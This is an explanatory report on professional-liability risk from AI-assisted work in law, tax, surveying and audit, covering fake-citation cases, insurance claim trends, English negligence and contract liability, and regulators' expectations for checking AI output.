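The best-known professional errors are easier to examine, although they tend to be ones that were cheap to put right.

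In Ayinde v Haringey (2025), a man challenged a London council's failure to house him. His barrister's written case cited five judgments that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, his law centre played down the problem instead of producing them. A High Court judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. In June 2025 a more senior panel of judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, but referred the barrister and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

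The barrister in the leading English case on AI citations denied using AI to write the document. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it, so even this case did not establish for certain that AI had produced them.

In Cork v Smith (2026), a much larger firm, Pinsent Masons, made a routine application to the High Court for a block transfer of insolvency appointments, which moves a group of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. A junior associate was involved in a letter to the court that contained a bogus citation. The judge found a "failure to supervise" and called the firm's letters misleading. Nobody opposed the application, so there was no other side to notice the error, and the judge said this made the court especially vulnerable.

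Pinsent Masons reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which soon afterwards issued a warning notice on misuse of AI. The firm also agreed to pay the additional costs the incident caused. Shahid gives no figure for these costs and does not mention an insurer.

Deloitte's error was in advice to a client, a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and refunded the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000.

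This is the closest of the three to a PI claim, because a paying client received faulty professional work. But the department got back part of the fee, whereas a PI claim normally seeks compensation for a loss the work caused. The department also said the corrections left the report's recommendations unchanged. If it had cut off people's benefits because of an invented source, the resulting costs could have been much larger than the fee.

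#### The cost to other lawyers

Australian courts and regulators have dealt with several similar cases. Kennedys' *From innovation to indemnity* describes a lawyer in Victoria who used false AI citations. The lawyer lost the right to run a law practice or handle trust money and must work as a supervised employee for two years. A solicitor in Western Australia relied on four fictitious cases and gave the court a misleading explanation. The solicitor had to pay costs and was referred to the regulator.

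In July 2025 an Australian judge made a law firm pay costs on an "indemnity" basis after its AI-enabled software produced incorrect citations. "Indemnity" here refers to a more generous way of calculating the other side's legal costs, and doesn't mean that the firm's indemnity insurer paid.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025 and has continued to grow. The cases come from many countries, and many involve people who represented themselves, so there was no professional to claim against. The total is a useful measure of how often courts notice the problem, but a poor estimate of how many clients have lost money.

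In most of these cases, the lawyer suffered more than the client. The court made the lawyer pay, or a regulator restricted the lawyer's practice, and the client may have had nothing to claim for. A client who lost a good case because the court rejected an AI-written argument could have a claim against the lawyer.

There appears to be no public PI claim or settlement over AI-assisted advice yet, in any profession, with named parties and a known amount. Kennedys, a law firm that works for insurers, called PI cases over AI "a matter of time" when it discussed the Australian cases in 2025. EPIC's seven insurers suggest that some have now been brought in the US, but give no details.

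Outside law, the available evidence from claims points mostly to causes other than AI mistakes. In a survey of 15 leading American insurers of architects and engineers, 60% reported that claims became more severe in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *A&E Professional Liability Market Faces Reckoning as Claim Severity Soars* (2026) attributes the resulting price rises to defence costs and "social inflation", the tendency of changing public attitudes to push up compensation.

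### Whether the claims are still on their way

One explanation for the gap is that AI mistakes have already happened but clients haven't discovered them. In English law, the Limitation Act 1980 normally gives a client six years to sue, counted from the breach for a contract claim and from the damage for a negligence claim. A client who could not have known about a negligent mistake at first may have three years from when they could have found out, up to 15 years after the mistake.

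AI use is recent by comparison. Snape cites a survey in which 69% of legal professionals used generative AI for work in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. So most AI-assisted legal work is probably less than two years old.

An example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that AI mistakes in work done in 2025 eventually lead to 100 claims, and mistakes in work done in 2026 lead to 200 because twice as many people use AI. Assume that 10% of claims arrive in the year of the work, and 20%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% arrive in the next five years. These percentages are invented, and real ones would differ by profession.

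| Year claims arrive | From 2025 work | From 2026 work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2026 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2027 | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| 2028 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 2029 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| 2030 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 2031 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

By the end of 2026 insurers would have received 50 of the 300 claims. The number would keep rising until 2028 even if every firm stopped using AI tomorrow. So the problem could be fairly large even if there are few claims now.

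But the delay would not hide a large problem completely, because some clients find mistakes quickly. If insurers had received only two claims by now, the same pattern would imply about 12 in the end. Howden's lack of significant claims is therefore some evidence against a very large backlog, while EPIC's survey fits the early part of a rising curve.

The delay also depends on the type of work. An opponent or a judge may check a court citation within days. An error in a will may stay hidden until the client dies, and an error in a lease may stay hidden until somebody tries to sell the property. Kennedys points out that solicitors also use AI to review contracts and investigate companies before a purchase, where it could misjudge a liability or produce a flawed valuation. Nobody is paid to look for mistakes in that work when the lawyer finishes it.

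Invented citations are a misleading sample of AI mistakes because they are unusually easy to find. Anyone with access to a legal database can confirm that a case doesn't exist. In EPIC's survey, the largest claims came mainly from transactions, where mistakes are harder to reverse and can take much longer to emerge, so the less expensive AI errors may have come to light first.

### Whether insurers are recording AI's part

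The other explanation is that insurers have already received AI claims but recorded them as something else. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a "grey area" in which AI probably contributed to a loss but nobody can prove it. Employees may use public chatbots without approval or use AI features built into ordinary software, according to Hinton, and most insurers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims.

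Professional claims seem especially likely not to be labelled as AI-related. Clients rarely know how a firm produced its advice, and the firm has little reason to volunteer the information. The insurer can often establish whether the firm was negligent and how much the client lost without finding out whether a person or AI wrote the first draft.

Even when AI is known to have been involved, the loss may not fall into one category. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes over whether the developer, data provider, system integrator or user caused an AI loss, with the cost falling on technology, PI or directors' policies. Public records are also incomplete because many cases settle out of court and lawsuits often finish months or years after the incident, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

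If AI were causing a large number of extra mistakes, total claims should rise, even if poor labelling hid AI's share of them. In the UK, Lockton reports stable claim frequency, and conveyancing notifications have fallen since 2020. Claims over wills and trusts have grown, but Shahid points to higher estate values, complicated families and tax changes. In the US, eight of EPIC's 13 insurers reported more claims overall, which EPIC links to economic pressure and cyber exposure as well as AI.

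These totals are some evidence against a large hidden rise in UK claims caused by AI so far. They can't rule one out, because AI may also prevent mistakes. If AI software prevented ten missed deadlines and caused ten wrong answers, the number of claims would stay the same, but AI would cause a much larger share of them. The total matters most to an insurer setting prices, but a firm deciding what to check needs to know about the ten wrong answers.

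### Evidence that would separate "not yet visible" from "not large"

Insurers could settle much of this with data that they already hold or could collect.

| Evidence | If AI losses are large but hidden or late | If AI losses are small |
|---|---|---|
| Claims grouped by the year of the work | Work from 2025 produces more claims than older work had at the same age | Recent and older work look similar |
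| A review of randomly chosen claim files | AI output often contains the error that caused the claim | AI was absent, or had no effect on the error |
| Firms that do similar work with more or less AI | Heavy users have more claims | Claim rates are similar |
| Problems that firms report before anyone claims | Reports of AI errors rise ahead of claims | Reports stay rare as AI use grows |

Two-year-old work will nearly always have fewer claims than six-year-old work, whether or not anyone used AI, so a fair comparison counts only the claims the older work had produced in its first two years. Insurers would also have to allow for recessions and property slumps, which lead more clients to look for somebody to blame.

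The file review could also overstate AI's role, because if most lawyers use AI, it will appear in most claim files whether or not it caused the error. Reviewers would have to find the error in the AI output itself, or check whether AI use is more common in files that led to claims than in similar files that didn't. This would be much easier if firms kept their prompts and drafts.

Michael Daum, who heads Allianz Commercial's AI Risk and Claims Center of Excellence, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". But Allianz sells insurance, including PI, and benefits when companies worry about unseen losses. Its statement that AI falls outside the top 20 goes against that interest, so it deserves more weight than Daum's claim. Allianz is also building a system to record AI claims by cause across all its types of insurance. If it publishes separate figures for PI,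 others will be able to check whether the hidden losses exist.

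## Who is liable when AI-assisted work is wrong

In a press release reported by Insurance Edge, Everywhen asks "who is responsible when AI gets it wrong?" but doesn't give a legal answer. In England and Wales, the firm that gave the work to the client is normally liable if someone there was careless or if it promised the client more than careful work, but not just because the work was wrong.

The most detailed guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), its July 2026 legal statement, concludes that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind any court, but judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets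 and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

According to the Law Society Gazette, the drafters also noted that nobody appears to have applied the law of negligence to an AI failure yet. The rules below are well established, but how judges will apply them to AI is still partly uncertain.

### What the client has to prove

Suppose a company wants to sell its shares in another business and asks a tax adviser whether a relief will exempt the profit from tax. The relief requires 12 months' ownership, but the adviser's AI tool gives six. The adviser copies this into a letter without checking it. The company sells after eight months and receives a £150,000 tax bill, which it would have avoided by waiting another four months.

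To win a negligence claim, the client must prove that the adviser owed it a duty of care, that the work fell below the required standard, that this caused the loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. The client can also claim for breach of contract. Section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business that supplies a service to do so "with reasonable care and skill", even if the contract doesn't mention it. Individual consumers have an equivalent right under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Negligence and contract claims usually require the same standard of work, and clients often bring both.

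The duty is easy to prove here because the client hired the adviser to answer this question. A bank that lent the client money after reading the same letter would find it harder to prove a duty, because it has no contract with the adviser and would have to show that the adviser had accepted responsibility towards it.

#### Whether the work was careless

A court compares the adviser with a reasonably competent tax adviser doing the same task, usually with help from expert witnesses and professional guidance. The usual test, named after the Bolam case, protects a professional whose conduct a responsible body of colleagues would support, as long as their reasons withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies this test to doctors who use AI, and the test works in much the same way for other professions.

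The adviser in the example would probably lose on this point. Anyone with access to the legislation could have found the 12-month rule in a few minutes, and few competent advisers would defend sending the letter without checking. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the Taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. The Taskforce also considers it careless to choose a tool without investigating it properly. A solicitor who puts a client's confidential information into an insecure system is also very likely to breach their duty, even if all its answers are correct.

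The adviser's best defence would be that relying on the answer was reasonable. Perhaps the adviser checked it, as most competent advisers would have done, against official guidance that turned out to be wrong. The claim would then fail, because nobody at the firm was careless, even though the client had lost £150,000. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform, describes a similar problem in healthcare. A hospital that used an AI system as intended, and otherwise acted reasonably, might not be negligent even if a patient was harmed.

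This defence seems more useful to a radiologist, who may have no independent way to confirm what an AI system has detected in a scan, than to a tax adviser, who can look up a tax rule. It would also be stronger for a difficult judgement, such as the value of an unusual business, than for a number printed in an Act of Parliament.

The Law Commission warned that AI could create "liability gaps", where nobody is legally responsible for a loss. But it also pointed out that people already suffer losses for which nobody is liable. For example, nobody is liable when a client suffers a loss from careful but mistaken advice given by a human adviser. The Commission made no proposals for reform in its paper.

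#### Whether the mistake cost the client money

The client must also show what would have happened if the adviser had given the right answer. If the client urgently needed cash and would have sold after eight months anyway, the adviser's mistake made no difference to the tax bill. If the client would have waited but the buyer might have walked away, a court can base damages on the chance that the sale would still have gone ahead.

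| What the court finds | Damages |
|---|---|
| Client and buyer would both have waited | £150,000 |
| Client would have waited, with a 60% chance that the buyer would too | £90,000 |
| Client was 20% to blame, because its finance director knew the rule and ignored the error | £120,000 |
| Client would have sold after eight months anyway | £0 |

Each row changes one fact and leaves out interest, legal costs and any other effect of delaying the sale.

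The client's claim could also fail if the business it sold was of a kind that never qualified for the relief, however long the shares were held. The client would then have owed the £150,000 on any sale, so it would have to show that correct advice would have led it to keep the shares or negotiate a better deal. Clients sometimes describe the whole tax bill as their loss when only part of it, or none, resulted from the advice.

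The client relied on the adviser's letter, so it hardly matters to the client's case that nobody can fully explain why the AI tool produced the wrong figure. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce thinks that in many cases an AI tool's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss.

Missing records can be a bigger problem, especially for the firm. A firm that kept neither the question nor the AI's answer may struggle to show that relying on the tool was reasonable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a court can also draw conclusions against a defendant whose poor record-keeping created the uncertainty.

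### Why the firm answers for the tool

The client can sue the firm, which accepted the work and sent the letter, but not the AI system, because English law doesn't recognise AI as a person. The broker WTW similarly warns firms in *AI isn't just a tech issue* (2026) that advice based on AI output is still their advice. In its example, a consulting firm's AI tool missed a coming change in regulation, so a client paid too much for an acquisition and sued. WTW presents the case as real but gives no names, date or amount.

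The Lloyd's Market Association's comparison of AI with junior staff has some support in English law. In Ayinde v Haringey, the High Court said a lawyer's responsibility for checking AI research was "no different" from their responsibility for a trainee's work, according to 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers that represented the law centre in the case. That judgment concerned professional duties, so it doesn't decide what a client must prove to get compensation. But a tax adviser would struggle to argue that a chatbot's answer needs less checking than a trainee's.

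The comparison is less exact when the supervisor has done nothing wrong. An employer is "vicariously" liable for an employee's negligence, meaning it must pay even if it was not at fault. If a trainee carelessly misread the 12-month rule, the firm would be liable even if the partner had supervised the trainee well. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that a firm can't be vicariously liable for an AI system, because only a legal person can commit the wrong. The client would need to show that someone was careless, such as the employee who used the tool or the partner who chose it.

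So a client could, in theory, be worse off when an AI system makes a mistake than when a person does. The difference is probably small if the mistake is about a tax rule that somebody should have checked, but it could grow if firms let AI systems do more work without review.

Some organisations owe a stricter, "non-delegable" duty. A hospital can be liable to a patient for a fault in a supplier's AI tool even if the hospital took every reasonable precaution. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce added this point to its final statement and gave hospitals and employers as examples. A court might not extend this duty to an ordinary firm advising a tax client.

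A firm that lets a chatbot answer clients directly takes a different risk. If the tax firm's client had got the six-month answer from a chatbot on the firm's website, no employee would have seen it. The Taskforce thinks a business will generally be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf. A clear warning that nobody has reviewed the answers makes liability less likely. No English court has decided the point yet, although a Canadian court held an airline liable for its chatbot's false statements.

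### Whether the firm can recover from the AI supplier

After paying the client, the firm may want the company that made or sold the AI tool to share the cost. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that the warranties, indemnities and limits on liability in the contract with the supplier usually determine who pays. A warranty is a promise about the product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss.

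These terms can leave the firm with very little. Suppose it pays £300 a year for each of 20 employees to use the tool, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to the last 12 months' fees, a common cap in software contracts. The firm could recover at most £6,000, or 4% of the £150,000. If the contract also warns that output may be wrong and makes the user responsible for checking it, the supplier can argue that it met its obligations and owes nothing.

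The same warning weakens the firm's defence against its own client, because it shows that the firm knew about the risk. If the firm's PI insurer pays the claim and pursues the supplier in the firm's name, the same cap normally limits what the insurer can recover.

The firm could instead seek a share of the damages from the supplier under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but it would have to show that the supplier was also liable to the client for the same loss. The client has no contract with the supplier, so the firm would usually need to prove that the supplier owed the client a duty of care and broke it. The firm's contract with the supplier may also rule out such claims.

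A developer's liability depends partly on the type of tool. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over uses it couldn't foresee, and people use such models for almost everything. The developer of a specialist product is more exposed. A company would be a much better target for a claim if it sold a tax research tool knowing that the tool often confused ownership periods and expecting advisers to miss the error. The developer's exposure also rises with how much the system does without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

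The difficulty of explaining AI output matters here because the firm must show what the developer did wrong, whereas the client only had to prove that the letter was wrong and careless. The firm could ask experts to repeat the question with different wording and settings, though the supplier may have changed the model since then. Even if this works, the developer will reply that the adviser failed to check the answer.

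Product liability law won't help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make a producer pay without proof of carelessness, but the Taskforce thinks it generally doesn't cover pure software. The Law Commission is reviewing that limit. Even if Parliament extended the Act to software, it would still cover only death, injury and damage to private property, not a company's tax bill.

### What the firm promises, and what it can limit

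Firms can agree to be liable for more than carelessness. If an adviser's engagement letter guarantees that every answer will be correct, the client need only prove that an answer was wrong and caused its loss. An adviser who reasonably relied on faulty official guidance would have a defence to a claim under section 13, but not to a claim under the guarantee.

A contract can also set an accuracy target or specify which AI system the firm must use (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026, *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*). Suppose a firm promises 98% accuracy when it uses AI to review 10,000 invoices. The contract allows 200 errors, so 250 would be a breach even if no competing firm could have done better. The client would still have to show what the errors cost.

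Some clients restrict or ban AI. Frank Maher of Keystone Law told Shahid that the solicitors' regulator had left some risks out of its warning notice on AI, including these client conditions. If the client in the tax example had banned AI, using the tool would be a breach of contract, however carefully the adviser checked the answer. The client would probably have lost nothing if the answer was right. If it was wrong, the client would still have to show that an adviser working without AI would have got it right, which shouldn't be difficult for a published 12-month rule.

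A professional indemnity policy may not cover a promise that goes beyond reasonable care, so firms should look for such promises before they sign a contract, including in terms the client has drafted.

Engagement terms can also reduce what a firm has to pay. WTW advises firms to explain the limits of their AI, allocate liability and make clients responsible for the quality of the data they provide. If the client gave the adviser the wrong purchase date, for instance, a clear term would help show whose mistake it was.

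A cap limits liability more directly. If the adviser's terms limited liability to £100,000 and a court upheld the limit, the client would bear the other £50,000 of the loss. But the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business exclude or restrict liability for negligence only if the term is reasonable, and never for death or personal injury. When judging a cap, a court considers the firm's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. A firm with £1 million of PI cover would struggle to defend a £5,000 cap on advice worth £150,000. Consumers have more protection. A firm can't exclude its duty of reasonable care to them or limit its liability to less than the price they paid, and a higher cap must still be fair.

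Section 13 applies automatically unless the contract expressly excludes it, according to HCR Law's *Spring inspection* (2026), but an exclusion must also pass the reasonableness test. A warning that "we use AI, which may make mistakes" has much less effect than an exclusion. It may satisfy a duty to tell the client about AI, which the Taskforce thinks some professionals will have, but the client is still paying for a competent adviser's opinion. A firm that wants to sell a cheap, unchecked AI summary should describe it that way, though a court might still treat the description as an attempt to avoid liability.

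### How the standard of care may change

Not using AI could also become negligent. Niya Phiri, a partner at Clyde & Co, told Shahid there would be a "tipping point" at which AI becomes part of assessing whether a solicitor has met the necessary standard. Phiri also said many firms expect that failing to use AI, or using too little of it, will eventually lead to claims. According to Hughes-Williams and Brain, Vos predicted in a March 2024 speech that there would be claims over using AI as well as over failing to use it.

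The Taskforce now agrees that a professional can be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the Taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours; an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in similar transactions that are too numerous for people to practically review one by one; and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

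In all three, AI either finds something that people miss or handles more material than they could. The tax question was different because an adviser who looked up the ownership period without AI would have got it right, and the client would have had no complaint. A claim would be more plausible if the client had 40,000 purchases on which it might reclaim tax, and the adviser checked 200 by hand and missed £150,000 of refunds that competing firms' software would have found.

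A&O Shearman objects that the choice between suitable tools should be left to the professional's judgement. The Bolam test gives this argument some support. If a responsible group of advisers still worked without AI for good reasons, such as protecting confidential data or avoiding known errors, a client could not win just by showing that most firms had adopted it. Hughes-Williams and Brain also point out that firms differ in their resources and how far they have adopted AI, which makes a single standard harder to define.

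A duty to use AI wouldn't remove the duty to check it. The adviser with 40,000 purchases might have to run the software and then examine the refunds it found before submitting a claim. The two duties are harder to reconcile when the AI is more accurate than the person checking it. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI finding could harm the patient by exercising the human oversight the Taskforce recommends. The court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have overruled the finding on the evidence available.

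For most advice work in 2026, unchecked AI output seems a more immediate danger than not using AI. A claim over unchecked output requires only a wrong answer that somebody should have caught, while a claim over not using AI requires proof that competent peers had already adopted a suitable tool and that it would have prevented the loss. That balance may change quickly as AI improves and professional bodies update their guidance. Courts judge work by the standards at the time it was done, so a tax adviser sued in 2030 over advice given in 2026 would need evidence of what competent advisers were doing in 2026.

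## Checking AI-assisted work before it reaches the client

A firm that checks AI output properly will catch some errors before they cost anyone money, and it will have evidence of reasonable care if one gets through. The procedure has five steps: record which AI tools the firm uses, limit uses it can't check, trace facts to their sources, have a named person review the work, and keep a record of the output and the check. UK professional bodies now expect most of this, though only some of what they have published is binding.

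### Which rules are binding

For solicitors, the main document on AI is *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued on 17 August. The binding rules are in the SRA's existing Codes of Conduct, and the notice covers how they apply to AI. But the SRA takes the notice into account when enforcing those rules, and anyone who fails to have proper regard to it risks disciplinary action.

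Surveyors have more detailed obligations. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a worldwide standard from their professional body, RICS, has been in force since 9 March 2026. RICS members must comply with requirements worded with "must". Recommendations worded with "should" are best practice, and a surveyor may use another method that works at least as well.

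The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for the technical teams that build AI tools at audit firms. The guidance explains how existing auditing standards apply and, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, creates no new ones.

Accountants and tax advisers in seven professional bodies must follow the Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT) code when they do tax work (Cattell, *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work*, 2026). ICAEW's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT to the ethical use* (2026) helps members apply the code when using AI.

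| Profession | Binding | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors | Codes of Conduct, including competent service, effective supervision and confidentiality | The SRA's AI warning notice and supervision guidance |
| Surveyors | Each "must" in the RICS standard | Each "should" in the RICS standard |
| Auditors | Auditing standards | The FRC's AI guidance |
| Members of the seven tax bodies | PCRT | The topical guidance on AI |

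### Record which tools the firm uses, and for what

RICS requires firms to keep a written register of every AI system that has a "material impact" on their surveying services. The register must give each system's purpose, the date the firm first used it and the date of its next review. An AI summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report would normally count as material, as would an AI recommendation about where to inspect a building for a fault. Firms must also keep a risk register covering problems such as bias and wrong output, and update it at least every three months.

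A useful entry identifies both the risk and the check, as in "chatbot, first drafts of lease summaries, which a solicitor then compares with the lease". An entry such as "chatbot, general use" is too vague to help a supervisor.

A firm without a register of its AI use may not discover that a tool is unreliable until a client complains, and may then be unable to work out which other files were affected. An early sign of trouble is two managers giving different answers about what their team uses AI for. Suppliers add AI features to ordinary software, so a register that nobody has updated for a year is probably out of date.

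#### Tools that staff use without approval

A register covers only the tools a firm knows about. An employee can paste a client's letter into a free chatbot on their own phone without leaving a trace in the firm's systems. People in insurance call this "shadow AI", and Rosanes (2026) wrote in *Shadow AI risk widens as governance frameworks lag behind* that the risk was widening in October.

The SRA has seen confidential client information in public AI tools. It cites a 2026 immigration case in which the Upper Tribunal said putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". The SRA thinks this will likely breach confidentiality. The client may also permanently lose legal professional privilege, which protects communications with a lawyer from disclosure. Paying for a tool may not solve the problem, because the provider may still store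 what users enter or use it to improve the product.

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. The issues under investigation include false citations, confidentiality and supervision. The total doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones, and it probably misses most private use, since somebody has to notice a problem to report it. A firm can better estimate private use among its own staff from an anonymous survey, its web traffic and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

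A ban may not be enough if employees find AI useful and have no approved alternative. A secure tool gives them less reason to use their own. RICS requires firms to provide training at least once a year to the people who use AI. It also generally forbids uploading private data without the written consent of those affected.

### Limit uses that nobody can check

Before allowing a new use of AI, a firm should ask how a reviewer would tell if an answer was wrong. A surveyor can compare an AI valuation with recent sales of similar properties. But if the tool produces a single figure for an unusual building, with no method or comparable sales, the surveyor may have little to check. An English solicitor who doesn't know Brazilian tax would have similar trouble checking a chatbot's answer about it. The firm could prohibit these uses, pay someone with the right expertise to review the output, or treat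 the answer only as a starting point for research.

RICS requires firms to assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, including the risk and consequences of errors. Before buying a system, a firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as gaps in the training data and the supplier's liability. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm must record the missing information as a risk. If a surveyor decides that an output is too unreliable for its purpose, the firm must tell the client in writing, with reasons.

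AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal with limited human input, need stricter limits. An agent that can email a client directly may send a message nobody has seen. The FRC describes "control points" at which a person decides whether an agent may continue. It warns that people can decide badly at these points if they lack technical knowledge or trust the machine too readily (automation bias).

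The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies takes a similar approach in a statement for accountants. Ross Martin's *CCAB weighs in on ethical AI use* reports that accountants can delegate tasks to an AI agent but remain professionally responsible, and need safeguards such as a "kill switch". The statement was still a draft when *AI ethics and compliance*, a guide from the software company Sage, described plans to discuss it in September 2026.

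When a firm skips this step, reviewers approve work they can't judge. The warning sign is a reviewer who never changes anything and can't explain what a mistake would look like.

### Trace every citation, figure and quotation to its source

The SRA expects solicitors to make sure that each case they cite in court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and supports their argument. A legal database search shows only whether the case exists. Somebody still has to read the judgment, because the AI tool's description of a real case may be the opposite of what the court decided.

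The same applies to a rent figure or a quotation from a contract. The checker should open the original document and find the passage. An AI tool can help pick out doubtful statements, but asking it to confirm its own answer is a poor check because it may repeat the mistake. The SRA gave a similar warning in an older risk report, which Legal Futures covered in *SRA: Lawyers "must not trust AI to judge its own accuracy"*.

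The FRC identifies five kinds of faulty output from language models, including invented material. The examples and checks below are illustrations based on an AI summary of an office lease.

| Fault | Example | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The summary quotes a clause that doesn't exist | Look for the clause in the lease |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a rent increase | Read the whole lease, or compare it with a list of essential terms |
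| Distortion | "The tenant must repair the roof" becomes "may repair" | Compare the wording with the original |
| Faulty reasoning | The summary concludes that the tenant can leave early because the landlord can end the lease | Work through the argument separately |
| Inconsistency | The rent is £40,000 on page one and £45,000 on page four | Compare the figures with each other, then with the lease |

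Tracing finds hallucinations and distortions well, but it can't find omissions, because a rent increase left out of the summary has no sentence to trace. In some work, this makes omissions more dangerous than invented clauses, since a reviewer who confirms all 20 statements in a summary could easily conclude that it is safe to send.

The SRA's *Effective supervision*, rewritten in 2026, includes a fictional case, not involving AI, that shows how long such an error can last. Six paralegals use a template to advise clients about leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise they need to read the leases too. The supervising partner doesn't sample their work or investigate the first complaints. The error continues for more than five years, and the firm has to compensate clients and pay a £15,000 fine.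 An AI tool with an outdated lease in its instructions could cause the same problem.

When nobody traces sources, the first sign of a fake judgment is often an opponent asking for a copy, but unopposed applications such as Cork v Smith have no opponent to ask. Good intentions also offer little protection. The SRA cites a 2026 family case in which an unregistered barrister misled the court with AI hallucinations. The court found that the barrister had not intended to mislead it, but was concerned that they had played down how serious it was.

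### Have a named person review the work

When a surveyor uses AI output that materially affects a service, RICS generally requires a written decision about whether the output is reliable. An appropriately qualified, named surveyor must prepare or supervise that decision and accept responsibility for using the output.

Naming the reviewer matters because when people share responsibility, nobody may check the work. The person who wrote the prompt assumes a manager will read the draft carefully, and the manager assumes someone has already confirmed the facts. The problem becomes obvious when a client questions a figure and nobody knows who approved it. A reviewer who signs off 80 reports in an afternoon is probably not checking them properly either.

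The SRA expects a supervisor's check to cover whether the work is accurate and meets the client's needs, whether staff followed the firm's policies, and whether they managed the file properly, so checking grammar and tone is not enough. Checking the final version may be enough for a short piece of advice, but in a long case the supervisor needs to see the work at earlier stages, before other decisions depend on a mistake.

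Reviewers also need time. The SRA gives the example of a solicitor who supervises ten paralegals but is so busy with other work that they check the paralegals' work only every few months, which it would not consider effective supervision. If AI lets each paralegal produce three times as many letters, a supervisor who used to keep up may fall behind, even with the same number of paralegals.

#### Delegated work after Mazur

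Supervision is central because a professional can delegate a task but not the responsibility for it. The Court of Appeal applied this principle on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (Mazur). The case was about the "conduct of litigation", which includes formal steps such as starting a court claim. By law, only authorised people, such as solicitors, may conduct litigation.

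The court held that a paralegal or other unauthorised person may do these tasks on behalf of an authorised lawyer. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) explains that the lawyer must keep responsibility for the tasks and provide proper direction, supervision and control. According to Brick Court Chambers, the court rejected the SRA and the Law Society's argument that an authorised person must specifically approve what the unauthorised person does.

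The amount of supervision needed depends on the work. According to a summary of the judgment in WAPI's *UK: Litigation Representation Delegation*, some tasks need approval in advance, but regular meetings and sampling the work may be enough for routine ones. The court left the details to the regulators.

The court amended its judgment on 22 April to make clear that inadequate supervision is not itself a crime, as Legal Futures reported in *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application*. Some early commentary, including Civil Litigation Brief's, had warned that it could be. An unauthorised person who is really running a case alone can still commit an offence, and poor supervision can still lead to disciplinary action. Nobody appealed, so the decision stands, according to Coupland (2026) in *Mazur*.

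Mazur concerned delegation to people, but this often occurs alongside delegation to AI. If a paralegal asks a chatbot to draft a claim form, the solicitor is responsible for the form and needs to know how the paralegal produced it. The SRA says AI output needs appropriate human review, and that an authorised individual must remain ultimately responsible for legal services delivered with AI. Legal Futures explains in *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* that firms may also use AI to help with supervision, as long as an authorised person remains accountable.

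#### Senior people's work

Firms tend to check junior staff most closely, but Zarina Lawley of the broker Miller Insurance told Shahid that the costliest claims "typically arise from senior fee-earners' work". This is probably because senior people handle larger and more difficult matters, though their colleagues may also be less willing to question them. Lawley recommends peer review at critical points in high-risk work, however senior the person responsible for the work, and warns firms not to overlook specialists in small teams.

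The SRA agrees that partners and consultants need supervision too. It suggests peer review of their work, particularly when the issues are new or complex. The reviewer doesn't have to be the more experienced person. The SRA thinks a solicitor who qualified three years ago could supervise an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience, if the firm has suitable systems and everyone is clear about their roles.

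A firm could also split the review of a partner's AI-assisted advice between a trainee, who would trace the citations and figures, and another partner, who would then consider whether the conclusion makes sense. The review would be better and cheaper than if either of them did all of it.

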